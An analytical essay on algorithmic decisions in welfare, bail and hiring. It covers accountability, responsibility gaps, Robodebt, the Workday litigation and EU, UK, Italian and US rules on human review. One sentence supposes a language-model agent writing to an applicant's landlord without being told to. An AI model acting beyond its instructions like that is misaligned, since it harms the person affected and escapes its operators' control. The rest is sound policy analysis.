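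The ideal cannot require officials to avoid generalising. A caseworker who accepts the undertaker's invoice relies on her experience that such invoices are usually genuine. The widow benefits from having a caseworker because the caseworker can ask what the money was, which keeps the facts of the case open.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in whether they depend on the facts of the widow's case. The statistic about deposits would still be 25 in 100 if she had been hiding wages, but the undertaker's invoice would probably not exist if there had been no funeral. Some philosophers of law hold that a finding against someone should rest on evidence that is sensitive to the truth in this way. Huq replies that such evidence matters mainly because it gives people an incentive to behave well. That is the state's interest, so he doubts that it gives individuals grounds to complain about statistical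 evidence if that evidence is more accurate. He adds that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, not to establish what someone did. His reply works for choosing whom to investigate, but less well if the office refuses the widow's claim because of the deposit, since it would then be treating her as someone who has already concealed income.

A person can also give reasons and listen to the reply. Software can send the widow a letter saying she was flagged for a deposit above 1,000 euros, which is a reason of sorts. But if she writes back that the money was for the funeral, somebody has to decide whether that is a good answer. A language-model agent could now handle the exchange, ask for the invoice and recommend closing the file, and it might be more patient than a tired official. However, it could not be embarrassed by the question or held at the next meeting to what it had said.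 How much that matters to the widow probably depends on how the conversation goes.

Mercy applies when an applicant has broken a clear rule. Suppose the law requires applicants to declare any sum over 1,000 euros within two weeks, and one took five because she was arranging a burial. A caseworker with the power to waive the penalty could do so out of compassion, without pretending that she met the deadline. Virginia's judges did something similar for young defendants. However, mercy favours people who can tell their story to a sympathetic listener. A widower who doesn't mention his loss will pay the penalty. If most caseworkers would excuse the bereaved, the office could treat them more equally by changing the rule to give them an extra month.

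The caseworker may also see that the rule does not fit the case. "Treat every deposit as income" makes sense for wages and regular gifts, but the money from the collection only passed through the widow's account on its way to the undertaker and left her no richer. To notice this, the caseworker has to ask what the rule is for. If officials had always counted such money as income, the records would contain only examples of the rule being applied, with no case labelled "error" from which the model could learn that the rule should not apply.

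### Doubts about a right to a human decision

European data protection law contains a version of a right to a human decision. Whether people have such a right morally is a separate question, and Huq points out that it is not obvious what the right would protect. People design every model and choose its data, so no decision is wholly a machine's. The right must therefore require a person to use judgement after the machine has classified the individual. Huq concludes that, in general, nothing makes this timing so important.

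Huq argues that accuracy does not justify a general right to a human decision. Even criminal courts promise a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare, not a correct verdict in each case, and a machine may offer a better procedure. In Flint, Michigan, the city used a highly effective model to decide where to dig for dangerous water pipes. It dropped the model in 2018 under pressure from residents, and then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Huq thinks that arguments about participation, reasons, individual treatment and society at large do not justify a general right either. He agrees that machine learning can give the state and large companies more power over people, but doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human. He also accepts that human decisions let the law adapt to new situations, but thinks other institutions could help it adapt instead.

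Instead he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that does not rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards. Such a decision might even be kinder, because welfare recipients often feel judged and some might prefer to deal with software.

The widow's case suggests some of what human judgement adds. A well-calibrated score of 0.25 is correct for her group, but she is among the 75 in 100 who concealed nothing. Better data on past applicants will not add the undertaker's invoice to her file. Huq himself retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom a housing programme turned down after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

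Huq also thinks that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. That exception could cover a good deal of ordinary administration, including whether money for a funeral should count as income. But the bail study gives his doubts about accuracy more support than they had in 2020. If most officials would rank cases worse than the model, a right to a human decision could leave applicants worse off on average.

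A narrower right would avoid some of this conflict. The widow could be entitled to have a person hear and record her explanation, but that person could not reweigh the rest of her file. The office could then apply a fixed rule that an applicant who documents a deposit is not investigated because of it. This would take the new fact into account while leaving less room for hunches about her address. The person hearing her could not show mercy or decide that the rule was wrong, so this right suits a decision to investigate better than a decision to refuse. It would also depend on applicants knowing that they may speak up, which is why Huq regards individuals as an erratic safeguard. A grieving applicant with poor Dutch may be the least likely to object.

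### Judging cases and choosing the rules

These findings do not justify letting a machine choose the rules. The algorithm that outperformed nine in ten bail judges did not determine how many defendants the city should release. Angelova and colleagues had to hold each judge's release rate fixed to make the comparison, because the right rate depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would have come to court. People had also chosen missing court and being arrested as the outcomes to predict. A city could accept every result in the study and take judges out of individual cases, but it would still need a public debate about how many defendants to release and which outcomes to predict.

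The two kinds of human judgement also have different strengths. A caseworker helps in the widow's case because she can learn a fact about one person. Managers who decide whether funeral collections count as income don't need to meet any applicant, and they can take a month to decide, consult people who have been through a bereavement, and publish their reasons. Their choice applies to everyone, so it cannot favour articulate applicants. But if they make a mistake, it can affect thousands of cases, while a bad caseworker affects only her own files.

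Virginia used risk scores that counted youth against offenders, and left judges who disagreed to correct for this case by case, which some did more than others. The state could instead have decided openly how much age should count. In Allegheny County, according to research by Gerchick and others that Saxena and Guha cite, the tool's developers combined risk scores for whole households, so a family could be labelled risky by association. The researchers describe such design decisions as policy choices made outside democratic oversight. Hotline staff could soften the effect in the cases they happened to question, but household scores were still used for other families.

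## Who answers for configuration and interpretation

Suppose the benefits office flags the cleaner, stops her payments for six weeks while an investigator looks into her earnings, and finds no error. She falls behind on her rent and wants to know who is responsible. The reviewer confirmed the flag, but had only three minutes to do it and no telephone. The analyst trained the model on the records the export tool returned. Managers set the cut-off to suit the number of investigators. The supplier designed a screen that showed the word "flagged" without the score.

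The cleaner may be asking who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, or who has to account for it. Mark Bovens, who with Zouridis described the shift of discretion to designers, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum could be a court, a city council, an ombudsman or the actor's own manager. The actor must explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and judge his answer, and he may face consequences.

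Someone can cause harm without being accountable or blameworthy. The programmer who gave the export tool its three-year default helped produce the model that flagged the cleaner, but he owes the city no explanation and probably did nothing wrong. The head of the benefits office may have to answer to the council for that setting even though she had never heard of it. A reviewer who invents a telephone call deserves blame even if nobody asks her about it.

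### Why nobody may seem responsible

Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, applied the older idea of "many hands" to software. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find one person whose contribution was both large enough and bad enough to justify blame. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safeguards, and the machine's error messages gave operators very little information.

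In the cleaner's case, everyone can truthfully point to somebody else, though each may still have been a little careless. Any large organisation has this difficulty, with or without machine learning, and the usual remedy is to decide in advance who will answer for what. Nissenbaum also described obstacles more particular to computing. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

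In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems create a problem that better organisation cannot solve.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. When a machine learns its behaviour from data, neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control that behaviour well enough.
3. So they are not responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
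4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible, although the harm is of a kind for which we would normally hold somebody responsible.

The usual reply is that designers and managers know they cannot predict everything such a system will do, and choose to use it anyway. A driver who sets off with a frosted windscreen cannot excuse hitting a cyclist by saying he never saw him. The analyst could not have known that the model would flag the cleaner, but she knew from testing that about 700 of every 1,000 people it flagged would have made no error, and the managers accepted this when they put the model into use. They may be able to justify the decision, but they cannot claim that they did not expect the model to flag people who had made no error.

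This reply is weaker when nobody expected that kind of error. Amsterdam's analysts corrected Smart Check for nationality, and in the live pilot it wrongly flagged women more often than men. They could hardly have predicted that exact result, but they could have guessed that correcting for one group might affect others, and tested for it. How much blame they deserve depends on which precautions were reasonable at the time. Even if they deserve none, the city is still accountable to its residents and owes them an explanation.

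The second premise also fits some systems better than others. The analyst can check in advance how the office's fixed scoring model treats any file she can think of. She can check much less of the behavior of an agent that might write to somebody's landlord without being told to. If it does, the managers have to defend their decision to let it send letters at all.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

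In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can protect a technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

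The reviewer could easily become a crumple zone, because her name is on the cleaner's file and the managers' names are not. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff, who mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. His survey covers the content of the policies, so it shows how blame could shift to staff but not how often it does.

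Sometimes the person closest to the decision is at fault, for example if the reviewer ignored a letter about late wages that was in the cleaner's file. If the letter was only in the employer's filing cabinet, and the office had given the reviewer no way to ask for it, the managers should explain why. It is usually fairer to ask what the reviewer could have found out, with the time and powers she had, than to ask who handled the file last.

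### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping people responsible for what such systems do. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the system, including its staff and procedures as well as its software, to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. If the cleaner's employer pays her late, that is a good reason not to investigate her. The system tracks this reason if the reviewer can telephone her, learn about the employer and close the file. It fails to track it if no feature records late wages and the reviewer can't telephone, because the office will then investigate her whether or not her employer paid late.

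The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system both understands what it can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its effects. The office could fail this condition even with capable staff. The analyst might understand the model but regard its use as the managers' business, while the managers might accept that the decision is theirs but wrongly believe that "91% accurate" means 91% of flags are right.

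Under these conditions, people can control a system without approving each of its actions. Adding a reviewer at the end is not enough, because she may satisfy neither condition. But somebody still has to decide which reasons the system should track. The finance department may want to recover as much money as possible, while the cleaner wants the office to leave honest people alone. Requiring only one informed person is also a weak standard for an office that handles 10,000 applications, especially if she has no authority to change anything.

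### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, used fixed rules and no machine learning. It is relevant because a few officials made choices about data and interpretation once, and the department then applied those choices to everybody. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, later traced the proposal to the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

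People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the department looked for overpayments by taking each person's annual income from tax office data and averaging it across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$13,000, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Dividing A$13,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$500 for each one, including those in which she had no work.

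Under a simplified benefit rule, she loses 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would reduce her benefit by A$200, so the calculation shows an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

Another woman who earned A$500 in all 26 fortnights, and concealed it while she claimed, would also have an annual total of A$13,000. Officials could not distinguish the two women using the tax record alone, so they had to choose whether to look for further evidence or treat everyone's earnings as steady. They chose the second for the whole country. A caseworker who made the same mistake about one person could have corrected it by looking at a payslip.

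Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. The scheme largely removed that check and left recipients to disprove the average. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old. If the recipient did not reply, the department could rely on the average.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. According to an overview published by APRA (2024), Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, the Commission found the results inaccurate and contrary to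 the income rules in the Social Security Act.

Robodebt does not fit the responsibility-gap argument, because anyone could work out in advance what dividing by 26 would do to a person with irregular earnings. The Commission found that government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. It also found that Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry about this. Morrison rejected the finding. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) reported that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality.

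Many hands are a better explanation, but only a partial one, since some of the people involved knew enough to stop the scheme. The forum, the other half of Bovens's relation, failed for several years. Holmes's report contained damning comments on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). A person with a complaint about the government might have turned to either office.

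To find out who had known what, the Commission questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The calculation under investigation fits on one line. With a trained model, investigators would also have to reconstruct which data, settings and tests the analysts used, and they could not do so if nobody had kept them.

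### When an agency buys its system

An agency that buys a system may never have had these records. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American agencies treat machine-learning systems as equipment and so let vendors make policy. Government purchasing rules aim for a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency that makes policy openly normally has to give reasons and hear from the public, but purchasing is largely exempt from these duties, even when the product contains choices about what to predict or which mistakes to tolerate.

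Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing his risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. One of his objections was that the tool took account of his gender. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the use of gender was "a serious constitutional question", but advised it not to hear the case because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. The Court declined to hear it. Wisconsin maintained that the tool assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each offender with a group of their own gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had ever deliberated about this, and concluded that the officials had left the choice to the vendor.

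The missing documents don't prove that no such discussion took place, but a defendant can make little use of a discussion that nobody recorded. Wisconsin was not unusual. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, which uses the child-welfare screening tool described in the previous section, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies didn't even have a record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success.

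Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to follow the procedures for making policy when they acquire such systems, including expert advice, public participation and written reasons. They also want "contestable design", in which the software shows its users the value judgements built into it and lets people revise them. The benefits office could start by using its contract to require the supplier to state which mistake the model treats as worse, hand over the test results, and give notice before changing the colours on the screen. This would cost money, and a small city may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. If it can't get them, its managers should at least have to explain why they bought a system they couldn't answer questions about.

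### Whether a vendor can be liable

In the American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants want to hold the vendor itself liable. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

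In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Lin held that a vendor can count as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether it uses staff or software to do this. By contrast, she reasoned, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet is not involved in the hiring decision.

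At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it has secretly designed to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who did not know the tool's purpose could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable. Unlike in Matthias's argument, the vendor here knows exactly what the software does, and the gap in responsibility would come from the law.

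Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. She let him proceed on a theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Workday might therefore be liable for its software even if it does not deserve blame in the ordinary sense. At this stage Lin was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, and Workday denies them.

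Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025 let applicants aged forty and over receive notice of the age claim and join it. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent a much larger class of applicants. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

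On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the class and break up the group of 15,000. The company described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions", according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny that quotes both filings. Workday said that two different companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also said there was no evidence that the features had scored most of the 15,000 people. Lin has not ruled on either request and has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

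Workday is in effect making a many-hands argument. It may be right that its customers made different choices, and if so, a single trial might be a poor way to judge them all. The plaintiffs' declarations concern roughly 600 employers, and Workday says only 112 of them had enabled a disputed feature. It adds that applicants reported the same rejection or silence whether or not the employer had enabled one. That is weak evidence that the features did no harm, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants with the features on and off, but Workday says the data the parties exchanged do not include age.

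Even if Workday wins both requests, individual applicants could still sue. But each would first have to find out which features each employer had switched on when she applied, and applicants normally cannot see this. Experts quoted by CNA suggest that few such lawsuits have been filed partly because many applicants do not know that employers use the software.

### Naming someone for each choice

The benefits office could spare the cleaner such a search by keeping a list of its choices, with a record of each and the name of the post responsible for it. The list has to include what happens after the launch because, as Meyer notes, somebody maintains a system, pays for it, and should keep evaluating it. The office should fill in the list before anything goes wrong, because people who write down their reasons afterwards tend to remember them as better than they were.

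Nobody exercised judgement over the three years of records or the points for a blank rent field, but the office can still name someone who must explain why it used them. The person in the last column also needs the power to change the choice, or she will become another crumple zone, blamed for something she could not control.

| Choice | Who made it | What record shows it | Who can be asked to justify it |
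|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model to pick applications for investigation | Head of the benefits office | Signed proposal and council minutes | Head of the office, by the city council |
| Predict "serious error" | Managers, on the analyst's advice | Note comparing the possible targets | The manager who approved the target |
| Train on three years of records | Nobody knowingly; the export tool's default | Export log, if the analyst kept it | Head of data analysis |
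| Include the rent field | Analyst | Feature list with reasons | Analyst, by her manager or an auditor |
| Add 0.03 to the score for a blank rent field | Nobody; the training program calculated it | Saved model, training data and test results | The manager who approved the model for use |
| Flag about 1,000 applications a year | Managers, through the staffing budget | Budget and dated cut-off setting | Managers, by the council |
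| Show "flagged" without the score | Supplier's designer | Contract and dated copy of the screen | The manager who signed the contract, who can question the supplier |
| Confirm the flag on the cleaner's file | Reviewer | Her reasons and a copy of what she saw | Reviewer; her manager for the time and powers she had |
| Keep using the model for another year | Managers, possibly just by letting it run | Annual review with error rates | Head of the office, by the council or an ombudsman |

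## What the law requires of human decision-makers

The benefits office can name a person to answer for each choice, but the law determines whether it must. Most of the relevant laws cover only part of the process. Some restrict final decisions made without real human involvement, and others concern what the reviewer must know and be able to do. A few apply to the people who chose the target, the records and the cut-off.

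Suppose the office now stops an applicant's payments for six weeks whenever a reviewer confirms a flag. The reviewer spends one minute on each of the year's 1,000 flags, or about 17 hours in all. She sees the score but not the file, and confirms 990 flags.

### The final decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of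 view and contest the decision.

Stopping someone's benefit has legal effects, so the office's position depends mostly on whether its decisions are "solely" automated. A person confirmed each flag, but the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines still treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. The guidelines require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The reviewer never sees the file, so she cannot consider all the relevant data, and the office's decisions would probably count as solely automated.

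Her agreement with 99% of flags is weaker evidence, because a reviewer with nothing to add to a score may be right to confirm it. It could still count against the office. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, if the human never departs from the system's recommendation, that may support an inference of rubber-stamping.

The office would then need one of the exceptions. It has no contract with applicants, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely. That leaves authorisation by law. Dutch law, for example, authorises automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, but not if they rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Dutch rule could therefore cover a computer that checks whether a family meets the fixed conditions for child benefit, but probably not a score that predicts which applicants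 have made errors.

The office might avoid Article 22 by continuing to pay people while it investigates them, since checking their paperwork may not affect them significantly. Temporarily stopping payments is harder to defend now that the Dutch Data Protection Authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, in August 2026. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found even temporary deactivations affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and concerned Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

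Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report. The authority based the fine on Uber's annual turnover.

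The Dutch authority found that no person had been involved in these decisions, so its decision does not show how much review would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question more directly in 2023, when drivers challenged earlier deactivations for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The benefits office would have the same difficulty showing what its reviewer contributed in a minute.

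### When the score is the decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

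The Court rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision. The Court set no percentage for how often a third party must follow the score, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

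If an outside agency supplied the benefits office's scores, the 990 confirmations would suggest that the office drew strongly on them. The ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to benefits. If it did, the agency would also have to comply with Article 22, even though it never stopped anyone's payments. *SCHUFA* can therefore make the people who design a score responsible for it, which a rule about reviewers cannot do.

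### Proposals and national differences

The EU has not adopted any reform of Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also specified that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. By March 2026, member states' negotiators appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22 from their draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights organisation. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) still described the article as giving people a right. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

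The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may now make such decisions in more circumstances, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

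A reviewer at a British benefits office who spent one minute on each case would probably fail the test too, but the consequences would be milder. Data protection law would allow the office to remove her and let the model stop payments, as long as it offered applicants these safeguards and did not use health data. A person would then review only the cases of applicants who objected.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026. It expects employers to assess how much people are really involved and to be cautious about letting software make final decisions, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). It also expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, which concern the model as well as the reviewer.

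Article 41 of Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 forbids employers to base final decisions on hiring, changing or ending employment solely on automated processing. The ban also covers disciplinary measures and performance assessments. According to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026), a law-firm summary, a person must decide effectively and independently, and employees cannot waive this protection by consenting. The GDPR, by contrast, makes an exception for consent.

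If an Italian employer had dismissals approved by a reviewer who spent one minute on each, they would probably be void. This could matter more to the worker than a fine, which goes to the state. But Article 41 excludes recruitment and candidate selection, even when a candidate is rejected before the next stage. Software could therefore reject 900 of 1,000 candidates without breaching Article 41, though the GDPR would still apply to those rejections.

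### The reviewer

The EU's AI Act regulates human reviewers more directly than the GDPR does, but only for systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The office's model would probably be on the list if it counts as an AI system, which is uncertain for some common scoring methods. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but not systems that profile people.

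Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system.

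Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. If the office built its own model, it would have both sets of duties.

Suppose the one-minute reviewer has taken a good course, can interpret a score correctly, has heard of automation bias, and may close any flag she likes. The office has met several of the requirements on paper. But she still has no information to help her decide which flags to close, so the office has probably not given her the support she needs. National Law Review, in a law-firm article on the Uber fine, likewise interprets the Act as requiring substantive, not merely procedural, oversight. The weakness of these articles of the Act is that they leave "effective" oversight to be judged case by case. They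 set no minimum time for a review and do not expressly require the reviewer to see the file.

The Act has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. An inspector could check whether two people had confirmed the identification, but both might still have deferred to the system.

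California's rules contain an unusually explicit test of human involvement. They apply to businesses, not benefits offices, and businesses must comply with the requirements on automated decisions from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s] human decisionmaking", which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

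1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. She reviews and analyses the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision".
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A lender's reviewer who spends one minute on each application might satisfy the first and third conditions, but she would fail the second because she sees only the score. The lender would then have to tell applicants about the technology before using it, explain its use on request, and usually let them opt out. If the lender gave her the applicants' files and enough time to analyse them, these rules would no longer cover the technology.

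According to Mondaq, the California rules do not always require employers to let job applicants opt out, but employers must still give notice, answer requests for access and assess risks. This exception does not apply if the tool fails to work for its purpose, assesses something unrelated to the job, or discriminates.

Colorado and Connecticut, whose requirements also begin in 2027, define the scope of their rules differently. A system may still be covered despite genuine, independent review if its output materially influences a decision (Colorado) or is a substantial factor in one (Connecticut). A lender covered by Colorado's SB 26-189 could therefore hire better reviewers and remain subject to the law. That law excludes certain fraud-prevention activities, which could matter to a business that uses flags as the benefits office does.

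### The target, the data and the cut-off

Article 10 of the AI Act is the clearest attempt to regulate the choices people make about data before a system is used on individual cases. Providers that train models for high-risk systems must manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose, which covers design choices, the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and any gaps. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

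Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". The benefits office would have to write down why an investigator's finding is a good measure of a problem application. The assumption behind predicting "was investigated", that caseworkers investigated the right people, would look weak once written down. An analyst who left out the pandemic months would have to consider what the model could no longer learn from them.

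The Act's rules on technical documentation require the provider to describe its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs. The provider must also manage foreseeable risks and state how accurate the system is. The Act does not specify which target the office must choose or how high it must set the cut-off. If managers had picked a cut-off of 0.10 only because they had staff for 1,000 investigations, that choice might be hard to justify under these rules, but the rules do not expressly forbid it.

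The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products. The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and other support, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek news report. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The GDPR already applies, so the office cannot wait until December 2027 to give its reviewer the file.

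The same regulation allows organisations to process personal data to find and correct bias, whether or not the system is high-risk, if the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. This could help a city that wants to test a system for bias by nationality, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, though the city would still have to choose which groups to compare.

### What applicants can find out

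An applicant could learn something about the configuration by asking for an explanation. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused her a contract for about ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

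The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

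If irregular earnings double the odds of an error, the office could tell the cleaner that steady earnings would have lowered her score from 0.12 to about 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.10. That would help her decide whether to send a letter from her employer. But she would not learn why the office trained the model on three years of records, or why the model predicts errors rather than deliberate fraud.

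She may also lose this right if the office improves its review, because the information is guaranteed only for decisions covered by Article 22. The AI Act partly fills this gap. Once its high-risk rules apply, people significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system's output can ask the deployer to explain the decision, even if a person made it. Italy's decree similarly entitles employees to know how much an AI system contributed to a decision and the main parameters it used.

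An agent built on a language model would make decisions harder to explain. In April 2026, the Dutch authority published a consultation draft on the right to an explanation. According to an article on Mondaq, the draft suggested that organisations using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to make automated decisions lawfully. This is one of the strictest positions so far, though it was only a draft. The article argues that organisations can still explain the data, policies and model version they used, and how they tested the system.

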